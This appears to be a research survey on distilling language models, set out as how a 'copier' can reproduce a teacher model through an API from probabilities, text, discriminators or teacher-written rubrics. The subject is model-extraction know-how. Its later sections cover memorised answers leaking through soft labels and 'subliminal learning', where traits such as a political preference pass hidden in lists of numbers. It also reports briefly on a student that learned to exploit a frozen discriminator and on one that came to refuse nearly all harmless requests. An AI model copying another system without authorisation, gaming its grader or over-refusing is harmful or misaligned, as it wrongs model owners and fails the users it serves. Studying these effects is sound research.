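The 3-billion-parameter student trained on the top 12 tokens predicted text worse than the student with no teacher, yet it scored a point higher on benchmarks and agreed more with the teacher. It ranked the likely tokens better despite having worse probabilities. A developer who looked only at benchmarks would have concluded that truncation helped.

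This partly explains why other researchers have found truncation harmless. Ghita and Desai distilled a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters into one with 1.7 billion, using 536,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. They varied k from 15 to the full vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the student scored 47.7% with the top 15 tokens and 47.4% with the full vocabulary, although the top-15 student's distribution was further from the teacher's. At 93.4% of positions, the top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the teacher's probability. The students also used greedy decoding, which can hide errors in the probabilities of less likely tokens.

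However, all the distilled students, including the one trained on the full distribution, scored lower than the 1.7-billion-parameter model had before distillation. Because the teacher's probabilities brought no benefit on the main test, this experiment isn't well suited to measuring how much benefit truncation removes.

Ghita and Desai also had to make an exception to the top-k rule. Qwen3 models mark the beginning and end of their reasoning with special tokens. Early students often failed to produce the closing token, which has very little probability at almost every position, so the researchers added both tokens to the kept set at every position. They didn't do this for a pair of Nemotron models. With the top 131 tokens, the Nemotron student matched full distillation to within 0.4 points, but with the top 26 or 13 it never closed its reasoning, and they couldn't score its answers.

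In an earlier paper, *BiLD*, Li, Zhou and Song (2024) argued that the tail is mostly noise. They distilled a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model into one with 3 billion and averaged the student's scores on 13 datasets. The student scored 66.56 with ordinary fine-tuning, 71.21 with the full KL loss and 70.57 with a top-k KL loss. It scored 71.85 with their own loss, which compares differences between the top 8 logits. So plain truncation didn't help, and the small improvement over the full KL loss probably came from the new loss rather than from discarding the tail.

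Khanbayov and Kurban also got mixed results. Their Llama student had a perplexity of 12.15 on new text with the top 256 tokens and 11.65 with the full distribution. But for two pairs of Qwen3 models, the top 1,024 tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than the full distribution. The choice of teacher and student mattered more than the number of tokens kept. Truncation did far more harm in a separate experiment where the student trained partly on its own text. At positions where the teacher was uncertain, the KL divergence was 4.03 with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full distribution. The researchers also tried to predict which settings truncation would hurt, but their prediction failed.

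### Repeated samples instead of probabilities

Anshumann and colleagues had the teacher's probabilities and chose to sample from them. A copier without them can build the same kind of target by requesting the next token 50 times after each prefix, if the API accepts any prefix and samples at temperature 1. A 200-token answer would then take 10,000 calls that each return one token, whereas an API that returns top-k log-probabilities gives a truncated distribution at all 200 positions in a single call. Sampling 50 times at each of the 10 billion positions in the smaller experiment would take 500 billion calls.

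Repeating a prefix is also a poor use of calls if the copier has plenty of text to draw on. Suppose the copier can afford B draws and takes m of them at each prefix. Let σ₁² be the variance of the soft-label gradient from one prefix to another, and σ₂² the variance that comes from sampling a single token. With B/m independent prefixes, the variance of the average gradient is

(m·σ₁² + σ₂²) / B

This is smallest when m = 1, because a draw at a new prefix reduces both kinds of noise, while a repeated draw at the same prefix reduces only one. Anshumann and colleagues had good reason to take 50 draws, since their teacher had already computed the distribution and further draws took almost no computation. For a copier who pays for every call, repeated draws make sense mainly when suitable prefixes are scarce or training the student costs more than querying the teacher.

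The experiment doesn't directly compare a teacher's probabilities with text sampled from the same teacher. Its baseline student learned from the tokens in the corpus, which other writers chose, so the gap between losses of 2.81 and 2.75 measures the value of having a teacher. The student closest to one trained on a single sampled token per position saw an average of 2.4 distinct tokens per position and reached a loss of 2.77, which closes about two thirds of the gap. All the prefixes also came from the corpus, so the results may not carry over to students that learn from the teacher's own answers.

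### Several answers to the same prompt

Copiers who control only the prompt can still send it many times, but this mostly gives them new prefixes on the same subject rather than repeated samples of the next token after the same prefix.

For mathematical reasoning, the balance between the number of problems and the number of answers sampled for each seems to matter little. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate several sets of 64,000 answers, ranging from 500 problems with 128 answers each to 16,000 problems with 4 answers each. They kept only the correct answers and used them to train four models. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same across the sets.

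One reason may be that the students were mainly learning a way of working through problems rather than the solutions themselves, and 500 problems may be enough to demonstrate that. In another of the paper's experiments, students trained only on incorrect answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct ones. But 500 problems would hardly be enough for a student that has to match the teacher on law or medicine.

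Increasing the total number of answers has had less consistent effects. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares students trained on one correct answer per prompt (8,739 answers) with students trained on every correct answer from eight attempts per prompt (57,380 answers). The table shows the students' accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Student | One answer per prompt | All correct answers |
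|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.6% | 51.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.0% | 23.2% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 48.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 74.9% |

More than six times as much text made a clear difference only for Gemma, the weakest of the five students. But Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, report significant gains from collecting many answers per question, which let them get at least 16 times as many examples from a set of questions. They were building a general reasoning dataset of 1.2 million examples and tested their students on harder mathematics as well as code and science, so the students may have had more left to learn. All three papers measured accuracy on benchmarks, which can level off while a student's probabilities are still getting closer to the teacher's.

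### Probabilities and text on equal budgets

*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) compared distillation from probabilities with distillation from text, using equal numbers of examples. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, sorted financial headlines into 35 categories. The students were copies of the teacher with half of it removed. Some trained on the teacher's next-token distributions and others on its text. In both cases, the training material was either the category alone or the teacher's reasoning followed by the category. The researchers scored the students against the teacher's labels, so the results measure how well each student reproduced the teacher's decisions.

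Students trained on the teacher's probabilities along reasoning traces classified best at every amount of data. When the training data contained only the category label, students trained on probabilities were the least reliable of all, and those trained on text had the most accurate class probabilities in the whole comparison. Probabilities may have helped only with reasoning traces because each trace provides hundreds of distributions, while a label is only a few tokens long.

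The training methods also differed, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two kinds of information. Training on probabilities updated weights throughout the students' transformer layers, while training on text updated only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The text-trained students' scores stopped improving as the data grew. Some of the advantage of probabilities may therefore come from training more of the network. Attieh and colleagues' translation experiment avoided this problem by using small sets of added weights for every student, and the students trained on probabilities still usually did better.

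## Experiments in which the student's own text is graded

A student trained on its teacher's text learns to continue prefixes that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, the resulting prefix is unlike anything in its training data, and further mistakes are more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

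If a student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher never would, it has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 tokens without doing so. Researchers disagree about how much this harms the finished text. Agarwal and colleagues cite one paper that considers the harm minor and several that link the problem to poor writing. They borrow a remedy from imitation learning, in which robots and other systems learn to copy an expert. The learner acts for itself, the expert labels what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those labels.

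### Grading every token

On-policy distillation applies this remedy to language models. In Agarwal and colleagues' 2023 version, each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts. (In a mixed version, some batches come from a fixed dataset instead.)
2. The teacher processes these answers and computes its next-token distribution at every position.
3. The software measures the divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions at each position and averages the results.
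4. It adjusts the student to reduce this average, treating the text as fixed.

The student must already write passable answers, so Agarwal and colleagues started with students that had already had ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher had 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million to 800 million. On average, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the standard methods did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic.

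One of those standard methods also used the teacher's full distributions, but on a fixed set of texts, so changing the prefixes helped even when the student already had soft labels. In summarization, a student trained on its own summaries of 5% of the articles, and no human-written ones, did better than one given soft labels on the whole dataset. The benefit probably depends on the task, since Piskorz and colleagues' students did about equally well on arithmetic puzzles whether the prefixes resembled the teacher's text or the student's.

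Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by an AI company, describes a simpler form that needs one number from the teacher per token. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the log-probability of each token in it. The reward for a token is

r(t) = log p(yₜ | hₜ) − log q(yₜ | hₜ)

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is 0.41. If the teacher gives it only 0.03, the reward is −3.0. Reinforcement learning then makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. At a given prefix, the average reward is minus the reverse KL divergence.

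Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 answers from a stronger model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70% by training on text alone would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the text already existed.

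That estimate extrapolates a trend, and the text came from a different model than the one that graded the student. The result is good evidence that the method is efficient, but it doesn't isolate the value of probabilities. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as independent confirmation of an earlier one from the developers of Qwen3.

### The access this requires

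On-policy distillation needs evaluator access, meaning the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. If an API returns log-probabilities only for its own output, the copier can at best score the student's answers one token at a time, with a separate call for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's student wrote four answers to each of its 77,000 prompts. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, scoring them this way would take 308 million calls.

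The teacher's top-k probabilities may also leave out tokens needed to compare the models. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that a truncated forward KL compares the models on the teacher's most likely tokens, while a truncated reverse KL uses the student's. When a student makes a bad mistake, its most likely token may be far outside the teacher's top 20.

To train with forward KL, a copier who sees only the teacher's text but can choose the prefix can treat the student's answers like any existing corpus. At each position, the copier sends the teacher the text so far and uses the next token it returns as a hard label, which also takes one call per position.

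*OmniOPD* (2026) grades the student's text at fewer positions, concentrating on those where the student is most uncertain. It samples several passages from the teacher and estimates the teacher's preferences from how closely these passages match the student's in meaning. This replaces exact token probabilities with a rougher comparison of longer passages.

### Single tokens or whole answers

A developer with evaluator access still has to choose between grading each token separately and grading the answer as a whole. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that this choice can make a large difference, even though a perfect copy of the teacher would score best under either method.

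The whole-answer method minimises the reverse KL between the models' distributions over complete texts. Let R(v) be the reverse KL between their continuations after a token v. Strauss and colleagues prove that the whole-answer gradient at each position pushes the student towards

p̄(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(−R(v))

instead of the teacher's own distribution p. The student therefore favours tokens after which it already agrees with the teacher, even if the teacher would hardly ever write them. Strauss and colleagues call this future agreement bias.

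Their example is a path with 15 left-or-right turns, where the goal is to turn left every time. The teacher turns left with probability 0.9999, but if the first turn was to the right, it chooses every later turn at random. A new student also chooses at random, so after a wrong first turn the two models have the same probabilities and R is 0. After a correct first turn, they differ by 3.91 at each of the other 14 turns, so R is about 55. The factor exp(−55) outweighs the teacher's preference for left, and p̄ is more than 10¹⁹ times higher for the wrong first turn than for the correct one.

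In a simulation with these numbers, the student graded on whole answers soon put almost all its probability on the wrong first turn and corrected this only after learning the later turns. Token-by-token grading avoided the problem. For a similar teacher, Strauss and colleagues prove that training time grows exponentially with the square of the path's length under whole-answer grading, but only slightly faster than the length under token-by-token grading.

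A similar failure occurred with real language models. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that refused 17.5% of the harmless ones. With whole-answer grading, the student came to refuse nearly all the harmless requests. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once an answer begins as a refusal, the two models' predictions for the rest of it differ little. Token-by-token grading moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's. Whole-answer grading's bias towards the approach that is easiest for the student to copy can help if that approach also gives correct answers.

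The choice between forward and reverse KL also matters. Reverse KL gives a very small gradient for tokens to which the student assigns low probability. Strauss and colleagues measured how much this slows learning, using 96 Python functions released after the student model. With forward KL, the student soon named the functions about as often as the teacher did, while with reverse KL it improved slowly. In mathematics, where the students could already solve some problems, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher.

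The single-number reward estimates reverse KL, but it can only reward tokens that the student has written. This limits its use for copying a teacher model, because teaching the student something new requires probabilities or text from the teacher.

### A discriminator trained on text

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft replace the teacher's probabilities with a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator's score for each student answer is the student's reward. As the student improves, the discriminator keeps training on its latest answers. The researchers call this method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

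For each prompt, training lowers

− log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the best possible discriminator would score each answer as log(p/q) plus a constant for the prompt. In the toy example used earlier to compare the two losses, the teacher writes "Yes." with probability 0.72 and the student with probability 0.42. For "No." the figures are 0.1 and 0.2. If one model wrote each answer, the chance that the teacher wrote "Yes." is

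(0.72 × 0.2) / (0.72 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.42) = 0.77

The two scores, log(0.72/0.42) and log(0.1/0.2), differ by 1.23, and σ(1.23) is also 0.77.

An ideal discriminator recovers the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities from samples alone. Using its score as a reward would minimise whole-answer reverse KL, possibly with the same future agreement bias. A real discriminator only approximates this ratio, because it is trained on one teacher answer per prompt and long answers almost never repeat.

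Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations. They first trained each student on these answers for one pass, while training the discriminator on the same prompts, and then ran two passes of adversarial training. GPT-4o then wrote its own answers and rated the students' answers against them, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary training on the teacher's text and 52.1 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher, GPT-5-Chat.

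A student can outscore its teacher without imitating it closely. The GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher and 319 for the student trained only on text. The text-trained student also shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. But in Ye and colleagues' human evaluation, GAD won more than half of its comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every case, so length probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

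The discriminator has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's.

Because GAD uses only text, it also works when two open models have different tokenizers. With Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher and two Llama students, GAD scored higher than ordinary training on text in seven of eight comparisons.

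### How fresh the student's answers need to be

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) got similar or better scores without a discriminator. They collected one answer per prompt from the student before any training and paired it with the teacher's answer. After a short period of ordinary training on the teacher's text, they used direct preference optimization to make the teacher's answer in each pair more likely relative to the student's.

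| Student | Before distillation | Teacher's text only | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

With three other test sets included, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons. Training the 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours with SODA, compared with 40 with GAD. Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from its original paper without rerunning the method, so the small differences in scores may not mean much. But the result casts doubt on whether the student needs continual feedback on its latest answers.

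Taking the rejected answers from the same student seems to matter more. When Chen and colleagues used another model's answers instead, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.0. Collecting new answers from the student partway through training also lowered it, to 48.5 or 47.8 depending on when they did so. They suggest that the newer answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, which made the contrast less informative. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the student's older answers to train the discriminator but rewards only its current ones.

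Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, identify another weakness in GAD. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. But the discriminator only learns to score the teacher's answer above all eight. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all eight scores are equal, which would leave the student with nothing to learn from. In a real GAD run, the spread of scores was less than a quarter of its overall level for about 15% of prompts. Differences that small may be mostly noise, and training magnifies them by dividing by the spread.

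### Criteria written by the teacher

A discriminator has to work out what makes the teacher's answers better. A copier can also ask the teacher, because even a text-only API will read a student's answer and comment on it. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, turn this into a training method with four steps:

1. The teacher writes four answers to a problem, and the student writes eight.
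2. The teacher compares them and writes a list of 4 to 12 criteria, called a rubric, with a weight from 1 to 5 for each.
3. The teacher marks each of the student's answers against every criterion as true or false, without seeing its own answers again.
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets, and training favours answers that score above the average of the eight.

For a problem whose correct answer is that no solution exists, the rubric's criteria included factorising the expression correctly and not guessing. One student answer was mostly sound but lacked a general proof, and it scored 0.77 on the rubric. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337, and it scored 0.23. When the teacher instead gave each answer a single overall score, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55.

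Hong and colleagues compared this with distillation from probabilities, using the same problems, teacher and student. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Both answered without the long reasoning that Qwen3 models can write in their "thinking" mode. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics contests and on AIME 2024 alone.

| Model | What it received from the teacher | Four contests | AIME 2024 |
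|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | Nothing | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the teacher's answers | Text | 17.3% | 26.7% |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities | 32.8% | 47.9% |
| On-policy distillation with amplified rewards | Probabilities | 35.3% | 50.7% |
| Rubric-based distillation | Text | 45.9% | 63.3% |
| Teacher | | 56.5% | 76.3% |

The rubric-based student reached the ordinary on-policy student's best accuracy on AIME 2024 with about a tenth of the training examples, and in 5.5 hours instead of 34.4. Hong and colleagues estimate the API cost of a full run at about $1,500. On these contests, withholding the teacher's probabilities wouldn't have prevented a student from copying its abilities.

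The size of the advantage is less certain because both comparison methods may be weak here. Thinking Machines Lab's student reached 60% on AIME 2024 by training on text, though it was twice as large and trained on far more examples. The on-policy baseline uses one log-probability per token. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of another paper, describes this approach as brittle in long tasks, and *On-Policy Distillation LLM Post-Training Interactive* (2026) describes a stronger version that compares the models over the teacher's k most likely tokens. Hong and colleagues also report that the amplified-reward method scored higher in its original paper, which used different training data and a different test procedure.

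### Likelihood and correctness

Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback. They measured how well each signal separates correct answers from wrong ones by its AUC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The rubric's AUC was 0.90, while the teacher's average log-probability per token had an AUC of 0.35, so it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

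The 0.35 figure comes only from answers by students trained with rubrics, and the full results are more mixed. The last two columns show how often each signal would push an answer's probability in the wrong direction, judged against the student's other answers to the same problem.

| Who wrote the answers | Rubric AUC | Likelihood AUC | Rubric wrong | Likelihood wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-trained students | 0.90 | 0.35 | 15% | 60% |
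| Probability-trained students | 0.88 | 0.52 | 20% | 50% |
| Untrained student | 0.86 | 0.66 | 25% | 47% |

For the untrained student, likelihood under the teacher was a weak guide to correctness but better than chance. Part of the later decline comes from combining answers from different stages of training. As rubric training went on, the students' answers became more accurate but less likely under the teacher, so more of the correct answers came from stages with low likelihood. The last two columns compare only answers from the same stage, which removes this effect, and there likelihood was never much better than chance.

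Likelihood also differs from the reward used in on-policy distillation, which subtracts the student's own log-probability, so the comparison doesn't test the training signal itself.

Likelihood can miss errors because a next-token probability measures how well a token fits the prefix, even if the prefix is wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the faulty reasoning. But it didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the reasoning before it.

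### Judgement in place of probability

In rubric-based distillation, the teacher supplies examples, writes the grading criteria and marks the student's answers. A teacher whose API returns only text can therefore still evaluate the student's work. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise describes rubrics as changing what the feedback verifies, from token probabilities to task criteria.

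Another experiment by Hong and colleagues suggests that the marking accounts for most of the improvement. With GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, they varied what went into the feedback and measured the same 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Feedback from the teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.2% |
| Rubric based on one teacher answer and the student's answers | 47.1% |
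| Rubric based on the problem alone | 60.8% |
| One overall score, no rubric | 62.5% |
| Rubric based on four teacher answers and the student's answers | 65.0% |

An overall score from the teacher gave 94% of the full method's improvement, and a rubric written without seeing any answers gave 90%. The contrast between teacher and student answers added only a few points here, although Hong and colleagues present it as central to the method. A rubric based on a single teacher answer did much worse than one based on none, perhaps because it penalised valid solutions that used a different approach.

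The student may also have known much of the mathematics already, and the feedback may mainly have taught it to use what it knew. Before this training, it scored 70.4% on AIME 2024 in thinking mode, more than the 65.0% it reached without thinking mode after training. Two other results fit this explanation. In thinking mode, rubric training raised the student's score by only 5 points. A Gemma student of similar size, which began at 6.9% on the four contests, reached only 8.4%. Hong and colleagues didn't include a student rewarded only for correct final answers, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the teacher's judgement adds to ordinary reinforcement learning.

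A learned discriminator can grade the student's answers in place of the teacher, as in GAD, but this can fail. In the same GPT-5.2-chat set-up, GAD reached only 27.5% on AIME 2024. Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could tell the weak student's answers from the teacher's so easily that its scores were little help in identifying the student's better answers. However, GAD can reuse stored answers, whereas rubric training keeps querying the teacher, with about 13 requests per problem, or some 220,000 for the full mathematics run.

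Solving problems is also a different goal from matching a distribution, so feedback that tracks correctness is the wrong guide for someone who wants a faithful copy of the teacher, mistakes included. Hong and colleagues' instructions even forbid criteria that reward copying a teacher's wording or method. Their rubric-trained student's accuracy rose from 22% to 63% in the analysis sample, but the average log-probability per token that the teacher assigned to its answers fell slightly, from −0.421 to −0.430. For the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, that average rose to −0.341, while accuracy reached only 45%.

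## Tests of how faithful the copy is

Measuring a student's fidelity requires comparing it with its teacher, and some of these comparisons require the teacher's probabilities. Benchmark scores are not enough, because a student can improve on them without becoming more like its teacher. Hong and colleagues' rubric-trained student, for example, became much more accurate but no more similar to its teacher.

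### Measures of fidelity

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses two measures of how closely a student matches its teacher. The first is top-1 agreement, which is how often the two models have the same most likely answer. The second is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, averaged over inputs. For a language model, each input is a prefix and each answer is a next token.

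Agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two accurate models will often agree even if neither is a copy of the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. To get a baseline, they distil a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. Only agreement above that baseline is evidence that the first student copied its teacher.

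Another test uses only the questions the teacher gets wrong. Suppose a teacher gets 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. An unrelated student with the same accuracy and independent errors would miss about 10 of those 100 and pick the teacher's wrong option on about 3. A student that repeats 40 of the teacher's wrong answers has probably learned them from the teacher. Real models share some errors because certain questions mislead all of them, so this test needs a control too.

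A copier with text-only access can make most of these comparisons:

| Measure | What the copier needs from the teacher |
|---|---|
| Agreement on final answers | Text |
| Agreement on errors | Text (and the correct answers from elsewhere) |
| Agreement on the top token | Text from greedy decoding |
| Which of two students has the lower KL divergence | Text sampled at temperature 1 |
| The KL divergence itself | Probabilities |

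The copier can have the teacher write a 500-token answer by greedy decoding, run the student over it, and count how often the student's top token matches the teacher's. One request gives 500 comparisons, but they cover only the prefixes that the teacher reaches by greedy decoding.

The copier can average the student's −log q over text sampled from the teacher, which estimates the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy. The entropy is unknown but the same for every student, so the copier can find that one student is 0.02 nats per token closer to the teacher than another, but not whether the better student is 0.01 or 0.5 nats away. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.) If the API reports the log-probability of each emitted token, the copier can estimate the entropy and subtract it.

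### How small differences add up

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. If a student diverges from its teacher by 0.01 nats per token, averaged over the teacher's texts, it diverges by 5 nats over 500 tokens. The teacher then gives a typical 500-token text of its own about 150 times (e^5) the probability that the student does.

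Suppose a teacher always chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while its student chooses the first one 57% of the time. The divergence is 0.0099 nats per token. Someone who sees a single token can guess which model produced it with at most 53.5% accuracy. In 500 tokens, the teacher uses the first token about 250 times and the student about 285 times, each with a standard deviation of about 11. Guessing the model by whether the count is above or below the midpoint is correct about 94% of the time.

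This observer has to know what to count. Someone with both models' probabilities can compute the likelihood ratio directly, but an ordinary reader might not notice any difference. The student's text also isn't necessarily worse than the teacher's.

A divergence of 5 nats also doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell the models apart. Suppose a teacher adds a particular warning to 1% of its answers, and a student gives those answers e⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the teacher's probability but is otherwise the same. This difference contributes almost 5 nats. But the other 99% of the teacher's answers give almost no clue to which model wrote them, so the best possible guess from one answer is right only 50.5% of the time.

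A small divergence does limit how well any test can tell the copy from the original. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the divergence over a whole text is 0.02 nats, no test can identify which model wrote a single text more than 55% of the time. For a 500-token text, that is an average of only 0.00004 nats per token.

### Students that depart from their teachers

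Even students with access to all the teacher's probabilities often fall well short of matching it. Stanton and colleagues studied mainly image classifiers. A small student network trained on enough images of handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, although the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have matched it exactly. Adding synthetic training images made this student more faithful but less accurate, because it had outperformed the teacher partly by failing to copy it.

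More data alone couldn't solve the problem, because the student didn't fully match the teacher even on the images it trained on. In a simpler experiment, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25%, the student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement, so training could find a nearly perfect match, but only when the student started close enough to the teacher.

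In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found a pattern in these failures. In most of their image and text classifiers, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence or uncertainty. Where an image teacher was unsure, the student was often even less sure, and where a text teacher was confident, the student was often more confident. This happened even when student and teacher had the same architecture.

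Their explanation comes from linear regression, where gradient descent learns strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. Suppose training stops when the teacher has learned 99% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one. A student that trains on the teacher's outputs for the same time learns 99% and 50% of what the teacher learned, or about 98% and 25% of the original patterns. The student therefore relies even more on the strong pattern than the teacher does. This can improve accuracy if the weak patterns are mostly noise, which would explain how a student can outperform the teacher without reproducing its outputs exactly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that, on small datasets, students that agreed more with the teacher also gained more from distillation, though none reached 100% agreement.

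Language models show similar gaps. In Anshumann and colleagues' largest experiment, training on the teacher's full distributions raised the rate at which the teacher accepted the student's tokens by about two percentage points, so distillation removed only a small part of the disagreement. The student had less than half as many parameters as its teacher, so its limited capacity may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

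Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested sequence-level distillation, reverse KL and a partly on-policy method on students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often the student and teacher gave the same final answer, and used BLEU to compare their written reasoning. Both measures can be computed from text alone. On most of the mathematics tests, neither was clearly related to the students' performance.

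Some of their agreement figures were high, such as 94.5% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, but high agreement on an easy test is weak evidence of fidelity. Two models that each solve 95% of the problems must agree on at least 90% of them. Another of their experiments suggests that accuracy doesn't require precise probabilities. Adding moderate random noise to the teacher's logits reduced one student's performance by only 3.6%, although much heavier noise ruined its performance.

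### Memorised answers in the probabilities

Soft labels can also reveal information about a teacher that its chosen answers don't. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, randomly assigned points on a plane to three classes and trained a small network until it had memorised every label. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on only the class labels scored about 30%, close to chance, because the labels followed no rule. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same points scored about 50%.

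The extra information comes from the form of the teacher's function. A linear classifier with two classes and 1,600 input features has 1,600 weights. Each logit gives one linear equation in those weights, while a class label gives only the logit's sign. With 1,600 independent equations, a student can solve for all the weights and reproduce every answer the teacher has memorised, including those for examples the student never saw.

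In experiments with a small transformer trained on modular addition, some students recovered all the held-out answers. The effect depended strongly on temperature. At a temperature of 10, the soft labels contained a lot of information about the teacher. At 0.1, they were almost the same as hard labels, and the student's results no longer depended on which teacher it had. Behrens and Zdeborová also found some leakage from a GPT-2 model that had memorised random sequences. These tasks are small and artificial, and a large model's probabilities may leak a very different amount.

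### Traits hidden in text

Text also carries information that a reader can't see. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a teacher's preference for an animal by training on lists of numbers, an effect they named subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models. It has four steps:

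1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction, tells the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 short lists of random numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything else, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the remainder.
3. A student that starts from the same model, without the system prompt, trains on these lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from the model without the owl prompt.

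The reproduction confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B for several animals, though training made the student less likely to name some others, such as elephants. Students picked up preferences for politicians more strongly. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, so it isn't a general property of language models.

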